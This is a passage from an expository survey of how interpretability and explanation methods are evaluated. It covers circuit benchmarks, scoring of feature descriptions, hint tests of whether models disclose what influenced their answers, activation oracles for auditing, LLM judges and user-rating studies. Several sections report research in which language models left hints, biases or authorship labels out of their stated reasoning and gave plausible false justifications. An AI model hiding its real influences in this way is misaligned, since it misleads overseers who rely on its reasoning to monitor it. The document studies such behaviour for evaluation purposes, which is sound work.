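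Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to carry out known programs in chosen components, called the circuit. During training, they ran each network on two inputs and copied one component's activity from the second run into the first. The output had to change as it would in the program if the component belonged to the circuit, and stay the same otherwise.

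The second requirement was essential. Networks trained without it gave the right answers, but components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. In networks trained with it, only the circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues swapped activity between inputs or replaced it with an average. When they set activity to zero, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although researchers widely regard setting activity to zero as an unreliable test.

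*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a network of this kind and four ordinary language models. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For the network with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

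The ordinary models have no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues used a removal test. They kept only the connections that a method ranked highest and replaced the signals in the rest with signals from a different input. They then calculated how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

- recovered share = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and averaged the distance from 1, so zero is a perfect score. The table shows some of the results for the sentence task.

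| Method | Known circuit (high is good) | GPT-2 (low is good) | Qwen-2.5 (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each connection's signal in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of the effect of replacing signals with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate of swapping, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity between components' signals | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

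The multi-step gradient estimate did well everywhere. Swapping each connection in turn was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this poor result arose because they ran the method, which is slow, on fewer examples, and because it does not account for combined effects. The columns also use different metrics, so the reversal may not be due to the networks.

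Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method finds the right place, replacing the activity there with activity from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On Gemma-2, the results for this concept were no better than chance. The methods may have failed, or the model may not add by carrying. The expected answer is based on the researchers' guess about how the model works, so a low score is as ambiguous as a heatmap's disagreement with a radiologist. But a successful swap, unlike agreement with a radiologist, is evidence about the model because it changes the model's answer as predicted.

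For known concepts in general, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a follow-up competition in which entrants used non-linear methods to improve substantially on the benchmark's results for finding concepts.

### Whether results on artificial models carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may work on an artificial model and fail on a natural one. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are very small and that each runs only one program, whereas a language model does many things at once. They reply that the benchmark is still useful for ruling methods out, because a method that can't find the circuit in a simple network won't give faithful results in a large one.

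That is a reasonable presumption, but their own results include a possible exception. A basic gradient method did poorly on their networks, which turned out to have unusually small gradients. They suspect the gradients were small because the networks were trained until they matched the program perfectly. If so, the method failed partly because of how they built the networks, and it might do better on a natural model.

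The failures that Zhou and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because their test used real photographs, a standard network and the kind of artefacts that get into real datasets. Only the labels were artificial. If a heatmap method puts a third of its attribution on pixels that can't help the model, an engineer has good reason to doubt it on the pneumonia classifier, where the lungs and the mark both matter. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that a method works, because the test made the artefact far more important than it would usually be. The test also doesn't show whether a person would notice the artefact in the heatmap or could use the heatmap to predict the model's outputs. Researchers test those questions separately, with planted faults and planted decision rules.

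Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone examines the real model. The engineer would use the same X-rays and type of network to train a model that has to use a faint mark, then check whether the chosen explanation method finds the mark. If the method misses it, clean-looking heatmaps of the real classifier are no evidence that the classifier is sound.

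## Scoring explanations written in words

Software can compare pixels to check whether a heatmap covers the mark on an X-ray, but it can't check a sentence such as "this feature responds to legal text" that way. Testers usually give the sentence to another language model, which either uses it to make predictions or rates its quality. The score then depends on that model and the test texts as well as the explanation.

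### Predicting when a feature is active

A sparse autoencoder can split a model's activity into millions of features, far too many for people to name. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask it for a short description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for individual neurons and introduced simulation scoring:

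1. A language model reads the description and some new texts, without seeing the neuron's activity.
2. It predicts how active the neuron is at each token (a word or part of a word), on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The tester calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

If p is the predicted activity at a token and a is the actual activity:

- score = average of (p − mean p)(a − mean a) / (standard deviation of p × standard deviation of a)

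A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they don't track it. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

Simulation is expensive because the language model has to predict a feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection scoring, the model reads the description and picks out the texts on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. With an open Llama model as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with $18,700 for simulation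 one token at a time. In the same study, people's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

### How a vague description gets a good score

Suppose a collection of 10,000 texts includes 500 legal texts, 20 of which are about evicting tenants. A feature is active on those 20 and no others, but its description is just "legal text". The tester picks ten active texts and ten silent ones at random. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used the same numbers of active and silent texts to score neurons.

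A scorer that follows the description gets all ten active texts right. Only about 5% of the silent texts are legal, so it makes about one mistake every two tests, with an average accuracy of 98% and a perfect score 61% of the time. But the feature is silent on 96% of legal texts, so an engineer who wants to know why the model misread an employment contract could waste a day studying this feature.

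If all ten silent texts were legal, the vague description would score 50%, no better than guessing, while "evicting tenants" would still score 100%. Testing on the whole collection helps only with some metrics:

| Metric, on all 10,000 texts | "Legal text" | "Evicting tenants" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of accuracy on active and silent texts) | 98% | 100% |
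| Precision | 4% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 1 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics penalize descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They started with neurons that had suitable descriptions. To imitate a description that is too broad, they doubled the number of inputs that counted as matching by adding inputs at random. To imitate one that is too narrow, they removed half the matches. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons when the description became too broad.

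Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample came from the neuron's most active inputs, as is usual in simulation scoring. This may explain why the top-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 when Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The paper also found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the way their descriptions implied.

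EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, has acknowledged that random texts that don't activate a feature are a weak test of an explanation's precision. It also asked a language model to write new texts that should activate a feature according to its explanation, and many of them didn't. The model may sometimes have written unsuitable texts, but an engineer can run the same check on a single feature in a few minutes.

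### One description for many features

An accurate description may not distinguish one feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had described by hand and found only 235 different descriptions. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features, in 18 layers of two models. Some of the experts' notes recorded differences that the short description left out, such as whether a feature was active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

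Detection scoring can't reveal this overlap, because it tests each feature separately. McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on similar texts. The scorer would see one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and use the description to tell which is which. "Plural nouns" would score about 50% if it fitted both. McCann didn't run this test. People wrote the 722 descriptions, and machine-written ones may well overlap more, but that is a guess. An engineer who wants to switch off a feature needs to know about the overlap, because the same description could lead to any of 101 places.

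### Random networks and unstable scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-model test to these scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the random copies' features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models' features. Scores dropped to about chance only in a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise.

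A random network responds to the same word in a consistent way, so a feature can be active only on "trainers". A description that says so is correct and deserves a high score, even though the network hasn't learned anything. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, but the average score didn't show this. The gap between trained and random copies was clearer in smaller models.

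In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model, holding some components at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. A developer therefore can't take a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

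The scores also change with choices in the scoring procedure that shouldn't matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability as the share of variation in the scores that came from lasting differences between features, so 1 is ideal and 0 means the scores are useless for ranking features.

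| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Language model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The two numbers in each cell are for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Rewording a description barely changed its simulation and detection scores, but using different texts changed the ranking of features almost completely. On both metrics, the ten best features on one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. An engineer who inspects only the top-scoring features is therefore choosing them largely by chance, unless the ranking holds up on a second sample.

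Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although its scores had matched human ratings best in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The test items may also contain clues to the correct answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on texts where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on texts where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description.

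Chen had built the number of marks in the silent texts into the rule. A different counting rule without that information still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. Nothing suggests that the language models were counting marks, and removing the clue didn't change the score of the one model Chen retested, so the published rankings aren't necessarily wrong. But a score of 0.84 is much less impressive when a rule that ignores the description can get 0.97, and Chen recommends reporting the two together. Another good check is to swap in a different feature's description. When Chen did this on texts without the clues, the average correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so the real descriptions did contain information.

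Even a description that passes all these checks covers only when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but a description of the texts that activate it got a detection score of only 0.6. An engineer who wants to repair the model's output has to change the feature's activity and see how the output changes.

### Testing a model's stated reasons with hints

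A model can also explain its answer in its own words. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and writes "shadow in the lower left lung". To check whether this explanation omits a reliance on the hospital's mark, a tester can add the mark to an X-ray that the model calls healthy. If the answer changes to pneumonia, the mark caused the change, and the model's explanation should mention it.

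In the version for language models, known as the hint test, the tester asks multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a professor favours answer B. The score is:

- disclosure rate = answers that switch to the hint and whose reasons mention it / all answers that switch to the hint

If 200 answers switch to the hint and 50 of them mention it, the rate is 25%. Some answers would have switched without the hint, because a model's answers often vary from run to run. Testers can estimate how many by asking the original questions twice.

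*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention the biases that influenced their answers. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A, and the models then chose A more often. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed such a bias. Only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

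Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, do better but still leave a lot out. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have very different rates.

When the disclosure rate is low, an explanation that doesn't mention the mark is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it. Suppose a model relies on the mark in 100 of 1,000 diagnoses and mentions it in 25 of those explanations. The other 975 explanations don't mention the mark, but 75 of those diagnoses, or 7.7%, still rely on it. An explanation without the mark therefore lowers the engineer's estimate that the model relied on it only from 10% to 7.7%. A mention is much more useful, because the engineer then knows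 what to erase from the next X-ray.

The rate also depends on how complicated the hint is. A model can copy "the answer is B" without any working, so there may be nothing to write down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that models had to work through, and reported in 2025 that the models nearly always showed this work in their reasoning. This is encouraging for testers who monitor difficult tasks, but a mark in the corner of an X-ray is more like the simple hint, so a model may use it without mentioning it.

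Testers also have to decide what counts as a mention and where to look for it. A model may discuss a hint in its written reasoning but leave it out of the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in models with publicly available weights. An engineer who can read only the final answer may get a lower rate of mentions than one who can also read the reasoning. The test also covers only the influences that the tester thought to include. A model that mentions following a professor's note could still leave out the influence of a hospital's mark.

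### Testing whether the reasons predict other answers

In the counterfactual test, the tester reads the model's stated reasons, uses them to predict its answers to altered questions, and checks the predictions. The tester doesn't have to guess what the hidden influence is. If the model's stated reason for diagnosing pneumonia is a shadow in the lower left lung, erasing the shadow should change the diagnosis. If the diagnosis stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

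The score is the share of correct predictions, which means little without a baseline. If a reader predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly with the reasons and 78 without them, the reasons have added only two percentage points. A vague reason, such as "Several features of the image suggest pneumonia", supports no prediction about the altered X-ray, so the test can't prove it wrong. A tester who counts only the clear predictions won't notice how uninformative it is. Testers should also report how many of the altered questions the reasons supported a prediction for.

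*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and the explanations that people found more plausible didn't lead to more accurate predictions. Researchers have also trained models to give false reasons, to see whether a test detects them.

A good counterfactual score means the model's stated reasons help predict its answers to similar questions. The model may still have reached its answer by steps other than the ones it wrote down, because a different process could produce the same answers. Accurate predictions may be enough for an engineer deciding whether a model is safe to use at a new hospital, provided the altered X-rays resemble that hospital's.

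### Training a model to read another model's activity

A tester can question a second model that reads the internal activity of the model under study, instead of asking that model for its reasons. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to serve as this second model. An activation oracle receives the numbers from inside the model under study, along with a question such as "Is this text about medicine?", and answers in ordinary language.

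*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training the oracle on a set of conversations about activity, on yes-or-no classification tasks, and on predicting the words that came before or after a piece of activity in web text. The web text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In all three tasks, the software inserts the activity after the oracle's second layer and scales it to match the size of the oracle's own activity.

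Testers score an oracle by asking questions with known answers, including questions unlike those in its training. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests, where the task is to find out something that a model doesn't reveal about itself.

A right answer from an oracle doesn't prove that the model under study was using the information. The oracle, like the probes on randomised copies of BERT, may only be picking up traces of the input text. A useful baseline is to give the same question to a language model that sees only the input text. If that model does as well, the engineer has learned nothing new from the oracle about the model under study.

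*Building Better Activation Oracles* finds faults in the conversation data and in the web-text task. It proposes better conversations, training on text that the model wrote, and reading activity from several layers and positions at once. For now, a developer can treat an oracle's answer as a lead and check it by changing the input or the activity.

### Language models as judges

The quickest way to score a written explanation is to ask a language model how good it is. There may be nothing to check the language model's opinion against, unlike in detection scoring, where it makes predictions that are right or wrong.

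Judges have well-documented biases toward answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers from their own family of models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists others from earlier research, including a preference for eloquent but less accurate answers. Unlike people, judges also mark down expressions of uncertainty. This is a problem when they score explanations, because the experts surveyed by Liao and colleagues wanted explanations to be open about their limits.

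Detailed instructions don't fully solve the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, so a judge told to rate faithfulness may be rating clarity. Asking the judge to explain its rating can bring its scores closer to human ones, but that explanation may be unfaithful too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels showing who wrote an answer and when changed the judges' verdicts, but the judges often didn't mention the labels when giving their reasons.

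Explanations also persuade judges easily. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) paired the same image, question and answer with different explanations. On average, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as a deliberate attempt to persuade them. A judge that sees only the X-ray and the written reasons for the faulty pneumonia classifier's output would probably prefer "shadow in the lower left lung" to "metal token in the corner", as a radiologist might.

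A developer can reduce some of these biases by showing the judge two explanations in both orders, keeping them to a similar length and removing any sign of who wrote them. Even then, without evidence of how the classifier works, such as its scores with and without the mark, the judge can rate only plausibility, and a developer shouldn't use that rating to decide whether the stated reason is true.

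## Ratings of satisfaction, trust and understanding

Researchers who test explanations on people often ask them what they think of the explanations. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and works equally well for a heatmap, a paragraph or a list of named features. But it only measures users' impressions, and an engineer can be very happy with a heatmap that hides a fault in the model.

### The questionnaires

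*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains a satisfaction scale that researchers still use. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After working with an explanation, users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). They rate, for example, whether the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" and "is useful to my goals", and whether it lets them judge when to trust the software. The ratings add up to a score between 8 and 40.

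An engineer who sees Map B might well agree with every statement, which would give this misleading map a score of at least 32.

To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which draft statements were worth keeping. The scale scored 0.86 on Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. That means the statements have something in common, but it could be general goodwill towards the software. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only negatively worded statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. The eight remaining statements are all positive, so someone who ticks "agree strongly" every time without reading them gives a perfect score.

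In another check, eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance because there were so few volunteers. The published scale only goes up to 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring method.

Trust questionnaires are older and mostly come from research on automation. One of the most widely used, from 2000, includes the statements "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Another from the same year has users rate their confidence that the system's advice is correct when it is unusual. High confidence counts as trust, though a tester ought to doubt such advice. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used separate sets of statements for trust and distrust and found a correlation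 of only −0.6 between them, so the two aren't simply opposites.

### Felt understanding and warranted trust

Researchers can ask people whether they feel they understand a model, but testing whether they do requires questions with right answers, such as what a classifier's score would be if a mark in the input were erased. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and kept the two kinds of measure separate. They found that explanations improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust.

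Ratings of understanding and trust also tend to rise and fall together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of charts from other explanation methods. People who read these explanations reported more understanding and more trust. Each extra point of reported understanding was associated with about 0.68 extra points of trust. Gains on both ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because a false sense of understanding could raise both.

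More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. Suppose engineers rate their trust in a sound classifier and in a faulty one, and without explanations they give both a 4 out of 7. One explanation method moves the ratings to 6 for the sound model and 2 for the faulty one. A second method moves both to 6. A hospital needs the first method, but the average rating with that method is still 4, so researchers who looked only at averages would conclude that it had no effect and that the second method succeeded.

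Hoffman and colleagues wrote that people have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust in any computer system, and that a good explanation should help them tell when to rely on it. They recommended measuring trust repeatedly during a task to see whether it falls after the system makes a strange mistake, though this requires the researchers to know when the system is wrong.

### Data scientists who explained the faults away

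The most relevant study for engineers is *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they regularly faced. They then built those problems into an exercise, using 1994 American census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Eleven people from the company each did the exercise with one of two tools. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can plot the model itself. The other five used SHAP on a more complicated model made of decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate. Everyone received a tutorial and answered questions aimed at each problem.

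| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were grouped into four uneven bands | 3 of 11 |
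| Changes over time | The question was whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | The task was to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests counted as finding one. The two problems that most people caught required common sense more than a close reading of the charts. The other four were in the data itself, and the eleven participants caught them in 11 of 44 possible cases.

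Their ratings did not show this. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings averaged 5.6 for confidence that they understood the charts and 5.0 for confidence that the explanations were reasonable.

The age problem was visible in the charts. Filling in 38 for so many high earners made the model's predictions jump at that age, and the GAM's curve showed the jump. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating, but both results reflected the same corrupted data. The GAM's curve would rightly score well on a faithfulness metric, and it also satisfied the user, even though the age data was still wrong.

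Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others largely stopped relying on them. One of the two had realised that SHAP's values were easy to misread and wanted to go back and check every answer, as the other participants probably should have done.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw the tools' real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real ones. But they rated the explanations as about equally reasonable, voiced suspicions no more often and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, roughly two-thirds rated the model as closer to ready for deployment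 than not.

Every chart had an axis showing a score, and only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the score meant. About half got it entirely wrong, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

One result supports the use of ratings, because self-rated understanding gave some indication of who could read a chart. Confidence in understanding the charts correlated at 0.49 with accuracy on four factual questions about them, such as which feature ranked third. GAM users were both more confident and more accurate than SHAP users. But reading off the third-ranked feature is much easier than noticing that its values are corrupt, and people with more machine learning experience tended to be less willing to deploy the model.

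Nobody in the study worked without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped or did harm. It also had only eleven participants, all of whom worked for one company.

The later surveys of practitioners by Krishna and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues fit these results but are less direct evidence. Neither team gave people faulty data and recorded what they missed, so the surveys can't show how common the behaviour Kaur and colleagues saw is today.

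### Explanations with nothing in them

People may rate an explanation highly because of what it tells them or only because they were given one. Medical researchers separate these effects with a placebo. The equivalent here is an explanation that contains no information about the model.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of people to copy five pages, and 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason, 93% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

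Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a diet app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. A third of the participants saw no explanations, a third saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

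| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they had understood the algorithm after the placebo than after the real explanation, although four people who saw the real one strongly agreed that they had understood it and nobody in the placebo group did. With ten people in each group, small differences like these mean little. The app was also a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place.

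A larger experiment found no such boost. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had about 100 online workers practise chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group saw only the moves. A second group also saw placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

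Shymanski and colleagues expected placebo explanations to raise satisfaction, but they found no significant differences between the groups' ratings. They suspect the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Test scores, which rewarded speed and few moves, did differ, averaging 0.129 for people who had read useful explanations and 0.102 for those who had read placebos. For a puzzle solved in two moves, those scores correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds. People who had seen no explanations averaged 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the useful-explanation group's average.

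Participants didn't rate the useful explanations as more informative than the placebos, so a study that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the difference in usefulness. But the researchers wrote these explanations by hand to teach chess tactics, so the result doesn't show that an engineer would learn anything about a classifier from a heatmap.

Placebo explanations seem to raise trust in some settings but not others. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one earlier study in which placebos increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. An explanation won't necessarily please people, but a developer can't rule out a placebo effect without testing for it.

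A placebo is also a useful comparison when people perform a task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model looked better on data from its own city but did worse in New York, much as the pneumonia classifier did worse in Indiana. The workers had to pick the model that would be more accurate in real use, which was always the New York one.

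Workers who saw SHAP explanations were right 61.6% of the time, 11.6 percentage points better than chance. But workers who saw random numbers in place of attributions were right 54.8% of the time, which leaves a gain of 6.8 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the workers who saw random numbers chose the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown. When two simple models' own weights served as the explanation, workers were right 50.9% and 54.2% of the time, no better than with random numbers.

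A good placebo for an engineer's heatmap would be a heatmap made from a different X-ray, or the output of an edge detector. The placebo has to look like the real heatmap, or participants will guess which group they are in.

### How often researchers involve people at all

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports on a search of a large publication database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested a test on people. The researchers read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations on people in some form.

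The true share of papers with a human evaluation is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that matched their search and counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of a short list of words, including "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. It would also have missed a paper that described its participants only in the main text. The total also includes papers that did not need a user study, such as those about faster algorithms.

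Other counts are much higher. Nauta and colleagues put the share at about a fifth of papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues put it at 11%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. The counts cover different kinds of papers, so no single figure is correct, but all of them are low.

They read 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts suggested a human test, and their more reliable finding is that 46% didn't contain one. Some of those only compared their explanations with human annotations. Of the 128 that did include one, 13 didn't report how many people they tested. Many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

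*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers known to contain user studies. It reports that most fall short on basics such as reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline comparison, or a placebo. Most also did little to reflect real users and conditions. Without a baseline, a satisfaction score of 32 out of 40 is almost impossible to interpret, because people might have given 31 to the model's output with no explanation.

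*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 of 206 papers gave no reason for the number of people they tested. Of 117 papers with quantitative studies, 94 stated at least some conclusions as facts about people in general, though they had evidence only about their own participants.

### What ratings are good for

An explanation that nobody can read won't help anyone find a fault, however faithful it is. A circuit diagram with 400 unlabelled components might describe a model's computation perfectly, but an engineer with a deadline won't use it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be whether people adopt it. They give the example of early medical expert systems, whose developers added explanations after finding that doctors wouldn't accept a diagnosis without one.

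Ratings can measure fairly well how usable an explanation is. If engineers say that a chart is confusing, takes too long to read or leaves out something they need, that is good evidence of a problem, and it's easy to collect. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant complained that the charts used incompatible scales, but many others didn't notice and misjudged how much each feature contributed. A single complaint can therefore be more informative than a high average rating.

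Ratings are safest for comparing two displays of the same information. If a bar chart and a table show the same SHAP values, neither is more faithful than the other, and the team may as well use the one people prefer. Using ratings to choose between LIME and SHAP, or between Map A and Map B, is much riskier. Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings were a poor guide even to how well people made decisions with an AI's help.

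Most of an engineer's other needs have to be tested against a right answer. People can't report a fault they haven't noticed, and engineers who feel confident that they have found the cause of an error still need to erase the mark and check whether the error goes away. Their predictions of how the classifier will behave in Indiana also need to be compared with what it does there. However, researchers can turn some questionnaire statements into tests. Instead of asking engineers whether an explanation lets them judge when to trust the classifier, researchers can show them 20 X-rays with the classifier's outputs and explanations, and ask which outputs are wrong.

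A developer might also ask a hospital's safety committee to rate the evidence it receives about a classifier. To test whether a high rating is informative, the developer could include explanations of a second classifier with a known fault, without saying which classifier each explanation describes. If the committee is equally satisfied with both sets of explanations, the developer shouldn't rely much on its approval.

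## Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

Instead of asking engineers whether they understand a model, researchers can ask them to predict its outputs and count how often they are right. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict the model's outputs on inputs they haven't seen. As in the counterfactual test of a model's stated reasons, what counts is the gain over the baseline without an explanation:

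- gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose engineers correctly predict the pneumonia classifier's output for 70 of 100 X-rays on their own, and for 79 after studying its heatmaps. The gain is nine percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

- normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

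Here that is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3, so the heatmaps removed 30% of the engineers' wrong predictions.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

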